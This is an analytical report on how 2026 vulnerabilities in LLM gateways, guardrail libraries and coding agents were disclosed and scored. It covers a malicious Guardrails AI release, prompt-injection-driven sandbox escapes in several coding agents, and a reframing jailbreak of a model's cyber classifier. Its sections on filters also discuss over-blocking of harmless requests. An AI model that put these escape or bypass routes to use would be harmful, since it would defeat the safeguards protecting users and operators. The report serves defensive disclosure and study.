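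OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1432* (2026), the entry for the same flaw in the Python community's advisory database, dates from July 7, 2026, almost 22 months after the CVE record. GitHub's data was available from the first day, and OSV links the entries as one flaw, so only a tool that read just the Python database would have missed it during that time. DepScope's list has a run of consecutive 2026 numbers for LiteLLM flaws that date from much earlier, so the Python database seems to have added many old flaws at about the same time.

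LiteLLM's records contain other disagreements:

- For the sandbox escape, DepScope's version field gives 1.83.10 as the fix, while the description in the same entry gives 1.83.11. A cautious user should install 1.83.11 or later.
- Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reported that CVE-2026-35029, a missing permission check, affects versions before 1.83.9. LiteLLM had said that 1.83.0 fixed it.
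- LiteLLM's blog links a login bypass to CVE-2026-48710, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026) lists CVE-2026-49468 for the same GitHub advisory. Someone who searches for one number may not find the other.
- LiteLLM's own advisory scores the unchecked guardrail code at 2.1 out of 10, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* scores it at 7.2. They used different versions of the scale, but the main disagreement is about the damage. Red Hat reasons that an attacker would control the whole LiteLLM process and could read its secrets.

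The difference in scores could matter in practice because many companies fix serious flaws first. One company might get to a flaw within days while another leaves it for months, depending on whose score their tools display. Red Hat's score seems to reflect the damage more accurately, though an attacker would normally need administrator rights first.

The records for CVE-2026-59821 were also published late. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) lists July 8 as the publication date and 1.82.0 as the fixed version. LiteLLM had reached 1.82.7 by March, so the fix was probably more than three months old by then.

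Advisories sometimes appear without a fix. The security firm X41 published its advisory on the sandbox escape on April 9, 2026, before LiteLLM had a patch. X41 promised temporary protections in the notice but did not list them, as Solar Designer (2026) pointed out in a reply on the oss-security mailing list. A later advisory included one, which was to block access to the feature that administrators use to test custom guardrails.

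### The malicious Guardrails AI release

Unlike the other records, CVE-2026-45758 concerns faulty code that nobody at Guardrails AI wrote. An attacker uploaded a malicious version, 0.10.1, to PyPI, the public site from which Python developers install packages. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) attributes this version to a group called TeamPCP and describes a worm that tries to stay on the machine, steals credentials and uses them to spread to other packages.

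| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11, 6 p.m. Pacific | The attacker uploads version 0.10.1 |
| About two hours later | Researchers have identified the malware, and PyPI quarantines the project |
| May 11, 10:49 p.m. Pacific | The first machine-readable record appears |
| May 12 | Guardrails AI publishes its advisory |
| May 19 | GitHub adds the advisory to its database |
| June 5 | GitHub publishes the CVE record |

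Gurucul, a security company, dates the project's advisory to May 12. In the text, which OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026) reproduces, the project told users to go back to version 0.10.0 and to treat any machine with 0.10.1 as potentially compromised. It also told them to replace every password and key on that machine and check their GitHub accounts for changes they had not made. Guardrails AI also announced that it would cancel all keys for two of its online services on May 13. The advisory entered GitHub's database six days after that date.

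This was mostly good advice, but the advisory has two weaknesses. It defines affected users as those who installed the version "on May 11, 2026". It was 2 a.m. on May 12 in London when the attacker uploaded it, so a European company that searched its logs for May 11 would have found nothing. The advisory also says that Guardrails AI's own systems received no requests from the malicious version. That isn't very reassuring, because stolen passwords would normally go to the attacker's servers.

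The CVE record, MITRE's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), listed a clean new version, 0.10.2, as an alternative to 0.10.0. It kept the advice to replace credentials but dropped the warning to treat the machine as compromised, which was useful because the malware tries to persist on the machine. Other databases were slow to add the new version. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026) still listed no solution on June 6, and CIRCL's *GHSA-XMPW-2VMM-P4P6* (2026) shows that GitHub's advisory listed no patched version on June 9.

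The Python database had a worse error. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026) marked every version up to 0.10.1 as affected, including 0.10.0, the version the project had told users to go back to. A developer who followed that advice could get a critical warning about a clean version. The entry is also inconsistent about 0.10.1, which is in its range but missing from its list of individual versions. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* has a different kind of error. Its second malware entry describes an attack on May 19 through a compromised account on npm, the JavaScript package registry, and the text seems to come from a different incident.

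No database could have prevented the installations, because the earliest record appeared almost five hours after the upload, when PyPI had already quarantined the project. An alert could only warn people that they might already be affected. Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, couldn't give even that warning until May 19, because it uses GitHub's database, which had no entry before then. The delay may have been due to volume. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* reports that GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories that month, over five times its usual number, and still couldn't keep up.

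GitHub has since started importing the collection of malware records that had the Guardrails AI entry on the first night, as its *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026) announced in July. Developers have to turn on malware alerts to benefit, as GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains.

Alerts also work less well for malware than for ordinary flaws. If a developer installed 0.10.1 and then went back to 0.10.0, an update tool won't find the malicious version and so won't raise an alert, but the attacker may still have the developer's passwords. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have avoided the malware, but it also delays urgent security fixes.

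In March 2026, attackers obtained a key that allowed uploads and published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM then strengthened its release process, but on October 21 that process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Checking the signature would not have protected users, because the signature was LiteLLM's own.

LiteLLM also plans to change how it releases ordinary security fixes. For the most severe flaws, it will first distribute the fix through a private registry so that organizations can upgrade before the patch and advisory become public, because attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a public patch into an attack. That danger is real, but users without access to the registry will run vulnerable software without knowing it, and the fix will be harder to keep secret as more organizations receive it. The plan could still be better than releasing the patch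 to everyone at once if the private period is only a few days.

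## Advisories for agent sandboxes and permission rules

Public advisories for agent sandboxes are easier to find than those for guardrail libraries, and most describe a protection that failed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cursor have published some. A sandbox has a stated limit, so a finder can show that an agent got past it.

### What a sandbox promises

A sandbox is supposed to prevent certain actions regardless of the model's output. In Claude Code, Anthropic applies the limits on files and network access to any program that a sandboxed command starts. A proxy server outside the sandbox allows requests only to approved domains. Anthropic considers both limits necessary. An agent with unrestricted network access could leak the user's keys, and an agent that could change any file could escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

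A permission prompt only ensures that the agent asks the user before acting, so it protects users only if they read it, understand it and are willing to say no. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask.

Many agents also use allowlists of commands that can run without user approval and denylists of operations the agent may not use. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) of the security firm Pillar Security point out in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that both are weaker than they look, because the same command can be harmless or dangerous depending on its options, and a denylist leaves out whatever its author didn't think of.

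If a sandbox allows an agent to write only in the project folder, one sandboxed command that changes a file elsewhere proves that the sandbox has failed. The vendor can repeat the same test after the repair. But one violent request that gets past a content filter proves little, and the finder may need hundreds to show that the filter makes too many mistakes. The CVE Program's exception for imperfect detection techniques doesn't apply to a sandbox, because a sandbox doesn't have to detect anything.

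Users rely on documentation to know what a boundary covers. Because Claude Code's sandbox does not cover the agent's own file tools, Anthropic warns that it is not sufficient by itself for fully unattended work. If a file tool makes a change that the user's permission rules allow, the sandbox has not failed, even if the user expected the sandbox to cover everything.

### Two advisories for Claude Code

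Anthropic published advisories for two escapes from this sandbox in early 2026. GitLab reproduces the texts in *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) and *CVE-2026-39861* (2026).

| | CVE-2026-25725 | CVE-2026-39861 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Code in the sandbox can't control what runs outside it | Sandboxed code can't cause changes outside the project folder without approval |
| Failure | The sandbox left a settings file unprotected in some cases, so code inside could cause commands to run outside later | A sandboxed process and Claude Code itself could together write a file that neither could write alone |
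| Affected versions | Before 2.1.2 | Before 2.1.64 |
| Severity (CVSS 3.1) | 8.8 | 10 |
| Published | February 6, 2026 | April 21, 2026 |
| Credit | edbr, through HackerOne | philts, through HackerOne |

Users with automatic updates received both fixes, and Anthropic told everyone else to install the latest version. Claude Code had reached version 2.1.32 by the day before the February advisory, so most users with automatic updates probably had the fix before the flaw became public. Fixes for guardrail libraries rarely reach end users this fast.

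An attacker needed prompt injection to exploit the second flaw reliably, which meant getting untrusted text into the model's context. Anthropic was right to treat the sandbox failure as a vulnerability, rather than attribute the problem to a model weakness, because the sandbox is meant to contain a model that has been manipulated this way.

The severity scores are less convincing. They differ on whether the user has to do something and whether the damage spreads beyond the component that failed. Both flaws let code affect the computer outside the same sandbox, but only the second was rated as spreading. With that rating, the first would have scored 9.6 instead of 8.8. On the newest version of the scale, the first scores 7.7, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026). A company that repairs only flaws rated 9 or above would have skipped the first advisory because of one debatable judgment.

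### Codex, Gemini CLI and Cursor

OpenAI published a similar advisory for Codex in September 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) describes a flaw in versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 that let the model's output determine which folder the sandbox treated as writable. The flaw has a severity score of 8.6 and was fixed in version 0.39.0. The notice lists a separate fixed version of the Codex extension for code editors. It also states that the block on network access still worked, so users could judge what the flaw had exposed.

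A later flaw concerned the approval policy. Codex wrongly classified some commands as safe and ran them without asking. OpenAI assigned the CVE identifier itself. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026) is unusually complete. It lists affected and fixed versions for each product and platform, offers temporary advice, and notes that the flaw left the sandbox on, so by default it could still block writes outside the permitted folders on macOS and Linux. Researchers at Compass Security found the flaw and reported it through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes such findings on to vendors. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) dates the report to June 2, 91 days before the CVE record came out.

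According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, automatically trusted every folder when it ran without a person present, as in automated build systems. In a mode that skips approvals, it also ignored the user's detailed list of permitted commands. The flaw has a severity score of 10, and Google's advisory credits researchers from Novee Security and Pillar Security.

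Users had to install the fix, version 0.39.1, and also review their automated jobs to decide which ones handled trusted material. Google warned that some jobs might fail silently after the update. Yet the advisory begins by describing an update to "harden" the product, so a busy reader could easily mistake it for a compatibility notice.

Tenable's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) records a sandbox escape that Cursor fixed in version 2.5. Version 3.0, released on April 2, 2026, fixed two more, each rated 9.8 for severity. The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) covered them on July 1. Another Cursor CVE covers a command allowlist that let some commands through without approval. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-2918* (2026) rates that flaw 7.2, and version 2.3 fixed it.

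Some sandbox fixes never get a CVE. The security company Aikido lists a flaw, fixed in Codex 0.81.0, that left sensitive settings writable from inside the sandbox. The flaw closely resembles CVE-2026-25725 in Claude Code, but Aikido published the Codex flaw under its own identifier and rated it low risk. Rapoport (2026), in *Every Codex Release Note Is a Security Receipt*, read seven weeks of Codex release notes and found security-relevant fixes that had a public explanation of the code change but no CVE or advisory. A product's number of CVEs therefore depends partly on its maker's disclosure habits.

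### The July 2026 disclosures

In July 2026 Pillar Security published seven findings about Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. In most of them, the agent wrote a file where it was allowed to, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on the file. The findings are similar enough to compare how the vendors responded.

| What failed | Agent | Vendor's response | CVE |
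|---|---|---|---|
| Project settings could run commands outside the sandbox | Cursor | Fixed in 3.0.0 | CVE-2026-48124 (June 15) |
| The agent could reach the user's files through Docker | Cursor | Fixed in 3.0.0 | CVE-2026-73218 (August 11) |
| The same exposure through Docker | Codex | Not treated as a bug | None found |
| The editor's Python support ran a file the agent had changed | Cursor | Fixed in 3.1.2 | CVE-2026-73217 (August 11) |
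| Path rules missed some Git settings | Cursor | Fixed in 3.0.0 | Pending on July 20 |
| The allowlist judged commands by name only | Codex | Fixed in 0.95.0, with a bounty | Pending on July 20 |
| The sandbox's denylist had gaps | Antigravity | Accepted as valid but downgraded | None listed |
| The editor ran a task the agent had written | Antigravity | Accepted as valid but downgraded | None listed |

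The Docker finding is the most direct comparison. Docker, which runs software in containers, works outside the agent's sandbox and has wide access to the computer. In its advisory, listed in the National Vulnerability Database as *CVE-2026-73218* (2026), Cursor acknowledges that an agent in sandbox mode could use Docker to read and change the user's home folder without a further prompt. Codex had the same exposure, but Pillar Security's *One Docker Socket to Rule Them All* summarizes the response for Codex as "not intended, but not a bug either". Pillar also names Gemini CLI in this finding but links only to Cursor's advisory.

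Cursor's response is better for users than arguing, as a vendor could, that Docker is a separate program the user chose to install. Many developers have Docker, and someone who turns on a sandbox can't be expected to know which of their other programs would let an agent escape it.

However, Cursor was slow to publish. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) appeared 74 days after the release of version 3.0. The Docker record appeared after 131 days, in August, three weeks after Pillar had publicly described the problem. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026), for the Python flaw, appeared the same day. Until each record appeared, an update tool that relied on CVE records could not warn developers on older versions about that flaw.

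OpenAI fixed the Codex allowlist flaw and paid a bounty for a high-severity report. But on July 21 Mend, a company that tracks flaws in open-source software, still listed it without a CVE, under Mend's own identifier, *WS-2026-0013* (2026), and with a score of 9.3. Two other Codex flaws do have CVEs. One is CVE-2026-19591, and the other scores only 4.1 in OSV's *CVE-2025-54558* (2025). In all three, Codex approved commands it should have asked about, so it is hard to see why only one lacks a CVE.

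Google classed both Antigravity reports as valid sandbox bypasses and praised their quality. It then downgraded them because an attacker would need to trick the user, or the user would have to trust a project containing hidden instructions. A flaw that is hard to exploit can reasonably get a lower score, but users should still be notified of it. Google had handled earlier Antigravity reports in a similar way. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Google's bounty page listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection of the browser agent as "known issues", which don't earn rewards. He also noted that Google was working on them.

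### How vendors decide what counts as a boundary

Since 2018, Microsoft has published its criteria for deciding whether to fix a reported flaw in Windows. The criteria don't cover AI agents, but agent developers face the same decision. Microsoft intends to release an update or guidance if the flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, a fix normally comes in a later version of Windows, if at all.

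Microsoft defines a security boundary as something that separates code and data with different levels of trust. It lists the boundaries in Windows, and anything not on the list isn't one. Each boundary has a goal, stated in a sentence or two. The goal for sandboxed apps, for example, is that they can't access or tamper with anything outside the sandbox beyond what their permissions allow.

Microsoft puts protections with known limits in a separate "defense in depth" category and doesn't normally release updates to fix bypasses. Two of these protections closely resemble the controls on coding agents. User Account Control requires an administrator's consent for system-wide changes, like a permission prompt, and AppLocker restricts which programs can run, like a command list. Microsoft promises to fix flaws in a stricter program-control tool, but not when an attacker misuses a program that the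 policy permits. That exclusion would probably cover the Codex allowlist flaw.

If agent vendors copied Microsoft's rules, they would repair sandboxes but treat fixes for approval prompts and allowlists as optional. OpenAI and Cursor are right to go further, and both have CVEs for approval failures. Microsoft reasons that bypassing an extra layer of defense does no direct harm unless the attacker also breaks a security boundary or uses another method, such as tricking the user. But a coding agent routinely reads untrusted text, so prompt injection may be enough to start an attack. If the sandbox is off, the approval prompt may also be the user's only protection.

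The agent vendors' statements are less complete. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the sandbox as the "technical execution boundary" that determines where Codex can write and whether it can reach the network. But when the Zero Day Initiative (2026) reported a Codex sandbox flaw in February, OpenAI replied that it was not in the default Codex product. The Zero Day Initiative published the flaw, still unfixed, on April 28 and could suggest no protection except restricting use of the product.

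Whether a component is on by default is a poor test of whether its flaws need an advisory. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, but Anthropic still publishes CVEs for it because the people who turn it on rely on it. OpenAI may have had better reasons in this case, but a public list like Microsoft's would have let the finders check the scope in advance. For each agent, the list could name the sandbox's limits, the programs outside the sandbox that the vendor considers out of scope, and what the vendor thinks a user agrees to by trusting a folder.

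### When the user has already trusted the folder

Coding agents often ask users whether they trust a folder before starting work in it, and vendors cite that trust when they reject vulnerability reports. Anthropic did so twice in 2026. In one case, the security firm Wiz had found that a malicious project could trick a user into approving a seemingly harmless edit while the agent changed a sensitive file elsewhere. Forkast quotes Anthropic's reply that this was outside its "current threat model", because users must confirm that they trust a folder before a session begins. Anthropic added that the user had also approved the edit. In the other case, Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that Anthropic considered trusting a folder to be consent to the project's entire configuration.

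This position has some merit. Programming tools have always run code from the projects people open, and no editor can make a hostile project safe to run. The CVE rule on well-documented changes by authorized users also supports it, because a vendor has kept its promise when a user turns on a clearly labeled setting and gets what the label described.

But users can only consent to something they have been asked about. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports Manifold Security's finding that a downloaded project could run a command through Cursor's command-line agent before the user had said whether they trusted the project. Cursor changed the agent to ask the trust question before running the command, but closed the report, partly because the user had to download or open an attacker's project and partly because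 the report had not shown a way past the trust setting. Manifold replied that the product is meant for opening other people's projects, and that an earlier Cursor flaw with the same precondition had received a CVE and a score of 8.8.

The command also ran outside the sandbox, even if the user had explicitly turned the sandbox on. According to Manifold, this was still unfixed in August. The user's decision to trust a folder can't excuse the flaw, because the user had also asked for a restriction that wasn't applied.

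Users can also only give meaningful consent if the permission prompt accurately describes the action. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* reports that in Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the file as a link to Claude's own settings, but the prompt mentioned only an ordinary project file, so the user had no way to refuse the real edit. Anthropic rejected the report but says it added a warning about such links in version 2.1.32. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 for Claude Code, so the warning may not have covered the case Wiz tested.

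An accurate approval prompt doesn't always protect the developer. In the Cursor allowlist flaw that scored 7.2, the developer could approve a correctly described, harmless command after an earlier action had changed what it would do. Docker, which sells a competing sandbox, makes this point in its account of the flaw. Cursor reasonably didn't treat the developer's approval as a defense.

A user's consent to trust a workspace means even less if they can't use the product without giving it. Mindgard's *Google Antigravity* describes a trusted workspace as a requirement for using Antigravity, so accepting one shows only that the user wanted to use the product.

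Other vendors assign CVE identifiers even to flaws that require the user to open a project prepared by an attacker, as OpenAI did with CVE-2026-19591. CVSS already gives a flaw a lower score if exploiting it requires user action. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for settings that a user can inspect before trusting a project, but weak where the agent hid what it was about to do.

### One design fault in several products

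Wiz found the misleading approval prompts in six coding assistants and named the fault GhostApproval. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reported in July that Amazon, Google and Cursor had fixed it, Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged Wiz's reports but not released a fix, and Anthropic had rejected the one it received.

Each assistant needs its own CVE record because each vendor has to repair its own code, and the fixed version differs by product. Wiz's *GhostApproval* lists CVE-2026-12958 for Amazon's assistant and CVE-2026-50549 for Cursor, with Google's identifier still pending. If the fault had been in a library that all six shared, one record for the library would have been enough for every vendor to refer to. A flaw in one product needs only one record, even if several teams find it. CVE-2026-50549, for example, is also one of the two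 critical Cursor flaws that The Hacker News credits to Cato AI Labs.

Similar flaws in different products also need separate entries when they are found months apart. Debian's *CVE-2026-19592* concerns a helper program for Git, the version control tool, that Codex could run outside its sandbox. The flaw closely resembles Pillar's Git finding in Cursor, but Cursor's fix doesn't protect Codex users.

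Separate records can mislead people when some vendors don't publish one. Someone who searched the CVE list for GhostApproval in July could have found entries for Amazon and Cursor and concluded that the other four assistants were safe, although two of them still had no fix. Each published record should link to the finder's full list of affected products, including those whose makers dispute the finding.

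## Rating and repairing bypasses of content filters

A content filter will always misjudge some requests, unlike a repaired sandbox, which either holds or doesn't. When someone finds a way past the filter, the provider has to decide how serious the bypass is and how many harmless requests it is willing to block to stop it. In June 2026, a dispute over how serious one bypass was kept an Anthropic model offline for almost three weeks.

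### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5, which was for general use, relied heavily on classifiers that block the model's response when they detect a dangerous cybersecurity task. Anthropic told CyberScoop that internal and external teams had spent 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5 before the release without finding a universal jailbreak.

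| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | The US government applies export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| June 15 | Security experts publish an open letter against the controls |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

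The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including, according to Tom's Hardware, its own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government imposed controls after learning that researchers at Amazon had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The bypass led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then trained an improved classifier to block this behavior, and the government lifted the controls.

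The government has said little in public about its reasons. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but in it Lutnick does not explain what danger they had seen. The most informative official judgment comes secondhand from Anthropic, which says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the original safeguards called for an emergency order, unless officials learned only afterwards how strong they were.

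Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration had been openly hostile toward Anthropic, and he questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the decision.

### The dispute over the Amazon report

Amazon's report is unpublished, so the public knows about it mainly from Anthropic and the bug bounty specialist Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to review it. She told The Atlantic (quoted in Willison, 2026) that Anthropic was not paying her, and told Techzine that she was the only outside expert to have read the report.

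By Moussouris's account, the researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris concluded that the model was working as intended, because defenders need to repair insecure code. Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models* quotes her as saying that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and reports her view that trying to fix it would only weaken the model for defense. She also signed the open letter, which asked the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them.

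Anthropic's tests partly support this. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration, so an attacker didn't need Fable 5 to get those particular results.

These tests provide less evidence about the technique than about the results. Researchers know the right answers when they use known and planted flaws, but such flaws may also be easy to find. It is unclear whether the same approach would have worked on a flaw that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, but outsiders can't check this without the report.

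The exploit demonstration is the hardest part to dismiss. Anthropic calls it code that shows how to exploit a vulnerability, while Moussouris describes scripts for testing patches. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a common way to test a patch is to run the attack and see whether it still works. But they fall into different categories under Anthropic's own rules. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. Fixing simple or already identified flaws is listed as "benign use", finding flaws that other models can find as "low-risk dual use", and developing exploits as "high-risk dual use", which the classifiers are supposed to stop.

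Anthropic's officials told the administration that the report did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The company nevertheless retrained the filter. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that the Amazon technique got requests in this margin past the filter but not dangerous ones. By this account, the filter mistakenly let through a request that Anthropic would have preferred to allow if it could have been sure of the user's purpose.

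### Why repairing a filter has a cost

Repairing a content filter usually makes the system less useful to legitimate users, whereas repairing a sandbox that ignores an empty list of permitted domains does not. A typical classifier scores each request for how harmful it looks, and the system blocks every request that scores above some threshold. If the provider lowers the threshold, the filter catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

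The provider can instead retrain the classifier on examples of the bypass. This can improve the trade-off, because the classifier may learn to recognize a difference between harmful and legitimate requests that it had overlooked. But retraining works poorly when the two look alike. For example, a request to repair code looks much the same whether the user maintains the code or plans to attack someone else who runs it.

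Suppose a filter receives one million requests a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Original filter | Lower threshold | Retrained filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 900 | 970 | 970 |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 0.5% | 2% | 1% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 4,995 | 19,980 | 9,990 |
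| Share of all blocked requests that were harmful | 15% | 5% | 9% |

Lowering the threshold stops 70 more harmful requests a day but adds 14,985 false alarms, or about 214 for each harmful request stopped. Retraining stops the same 70 and adds about 71 false alarms for each. Even the original filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in 200, and harmless requests are so much more common that it blocks far more of them than harmful ones.

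Whether 214 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm the missed requests could do. The number would be low for a filter that blocks instructions for making a biological weapon, but absurdly high for one that blocks insults. It also depends on what happens to people whose requests the filter blocks by mistake. With Fable 5, they get a notice and their request goes to the older Opus 4.8, so they still get an answer, though from a weaker model.

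Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. It acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. Its July list names debugging as a benign use that the classifiers are not meant to block, so the repair moves the filter further from its stated policy on debugging, while bringing it closer to that policy in another respect.

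Content filters can hinder defenders. Resilient Cyber's article on scoring jailbreaks describes using Fable 5 to look for recent research on the subject, until the classifier intervened and switched the conversation to Opus 4.8. In a later post, Moussouris objected to "trigger-happy guardrails" that hold back defenders while adversaries keep working. Her argument is strongest for vulnerabilities that many other models can find, because attackers can use those models instead of Fable 5. It is weaker for vulnerabilities that only the best models can find, because blocking Fable 5 then hinders attackers as well as defenders.

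A provider that reports only how much harm its filter stops can make almost any repair look good, since blocking every request would stop all of it. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that tests whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques and rates models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A provider could publish both ratings before and after each repair.

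### What "over 99% blocked" establishes

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the specific technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. This is good evidence that someone who repeats what the Amazon researchers did will now fail.

The strength of that evidence depends on the number and variety of the tests, which Anthropic's announcement does not give. If a filter blocked all 300 prompts in a randomly chosen test set, its provider could be about 95% confident that it blocks at least 99% of prompts of that kind. If the test set had only 20 prompts and the filter blocked them all, the true block rate could easily be 90%.

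A filter's block rate on the original technique doesn't measure how well it stops other kinds of prompts. An attacker whose approach stops working will change it, and the new version may look unlike anything in the provider's tests. A classifier could score over 99% on the original technique by learning only the surface features of the reported prompts, but it will stop few variants unless it has learned the general pattern behind the bypass. The provider can check this by testing the filter on variants left out of the training data, preferably ones that somebody else wrote.

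Repeated attempts matter too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a model's safeguards fail within one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, it gives 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time:

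1 − (1 − 0.014)^50 ≈ 0.51

Real attempts are not independent. A classifier tends to classify similar text the same way, so repetition helps an attacker less than the formula suggests, and a provider can suspend an account after many blocked requests. But an attacker can also learn from each refusal. A percentage for single attempts therefore can't show how long a filter would withstand a determined attacker.

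A better test of that is how much an attacker has to spend. In July, after the repair, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models to find the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the team could break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 apiece, but that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held. This is independent evidence that Fable 5's safeguards are strong compared with its competitors', and it covers much more than the Amazon technique.

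But a model that withstands one team's attacks may still be vulnerable to another's. Five days after FAR.AI published its results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that researchers had used a universal jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood FAR.AI's tests.

Anthropic says that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. In June, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber. The proof supports the CVE Program's decision to treat detection techniques as inherently imperfect, but it doesn't show how hard bypasses are to find, which is what matters for security in practice.

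### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

If some bypasses will always remain, providers need to decide which to repair first. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for this, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic argued that the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and that governments therefore had no agreed standard for when to act.

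Reviewers score each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools can do the same | It produces expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or techniques |
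| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it secret | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The reviewers add up the scores, and the total determines which of five levels the bypass receives: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

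If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak produced one especially dangerous result, because no repair is likely soon, or because the jailbreak could combine with other unrepaired findings into something worse.

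It makes mathematical sense to stop at a score of zero when a technique gains the attacker nothing. On a scale where each step multiplies the seriousness, adding points is like multiplying the attacker's gain, the number of targets, and the likelihood of an attack. If the gain is zero, the product should be zero. The scale needs a separate rule for this because, with addition alone, a useless technique could still collect points for being easy and public.

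Anthropic illustrates the effect with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used Java logging library that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and the model had found the flaw when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the gain is zero because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The jailbreak is therefore rated CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing.

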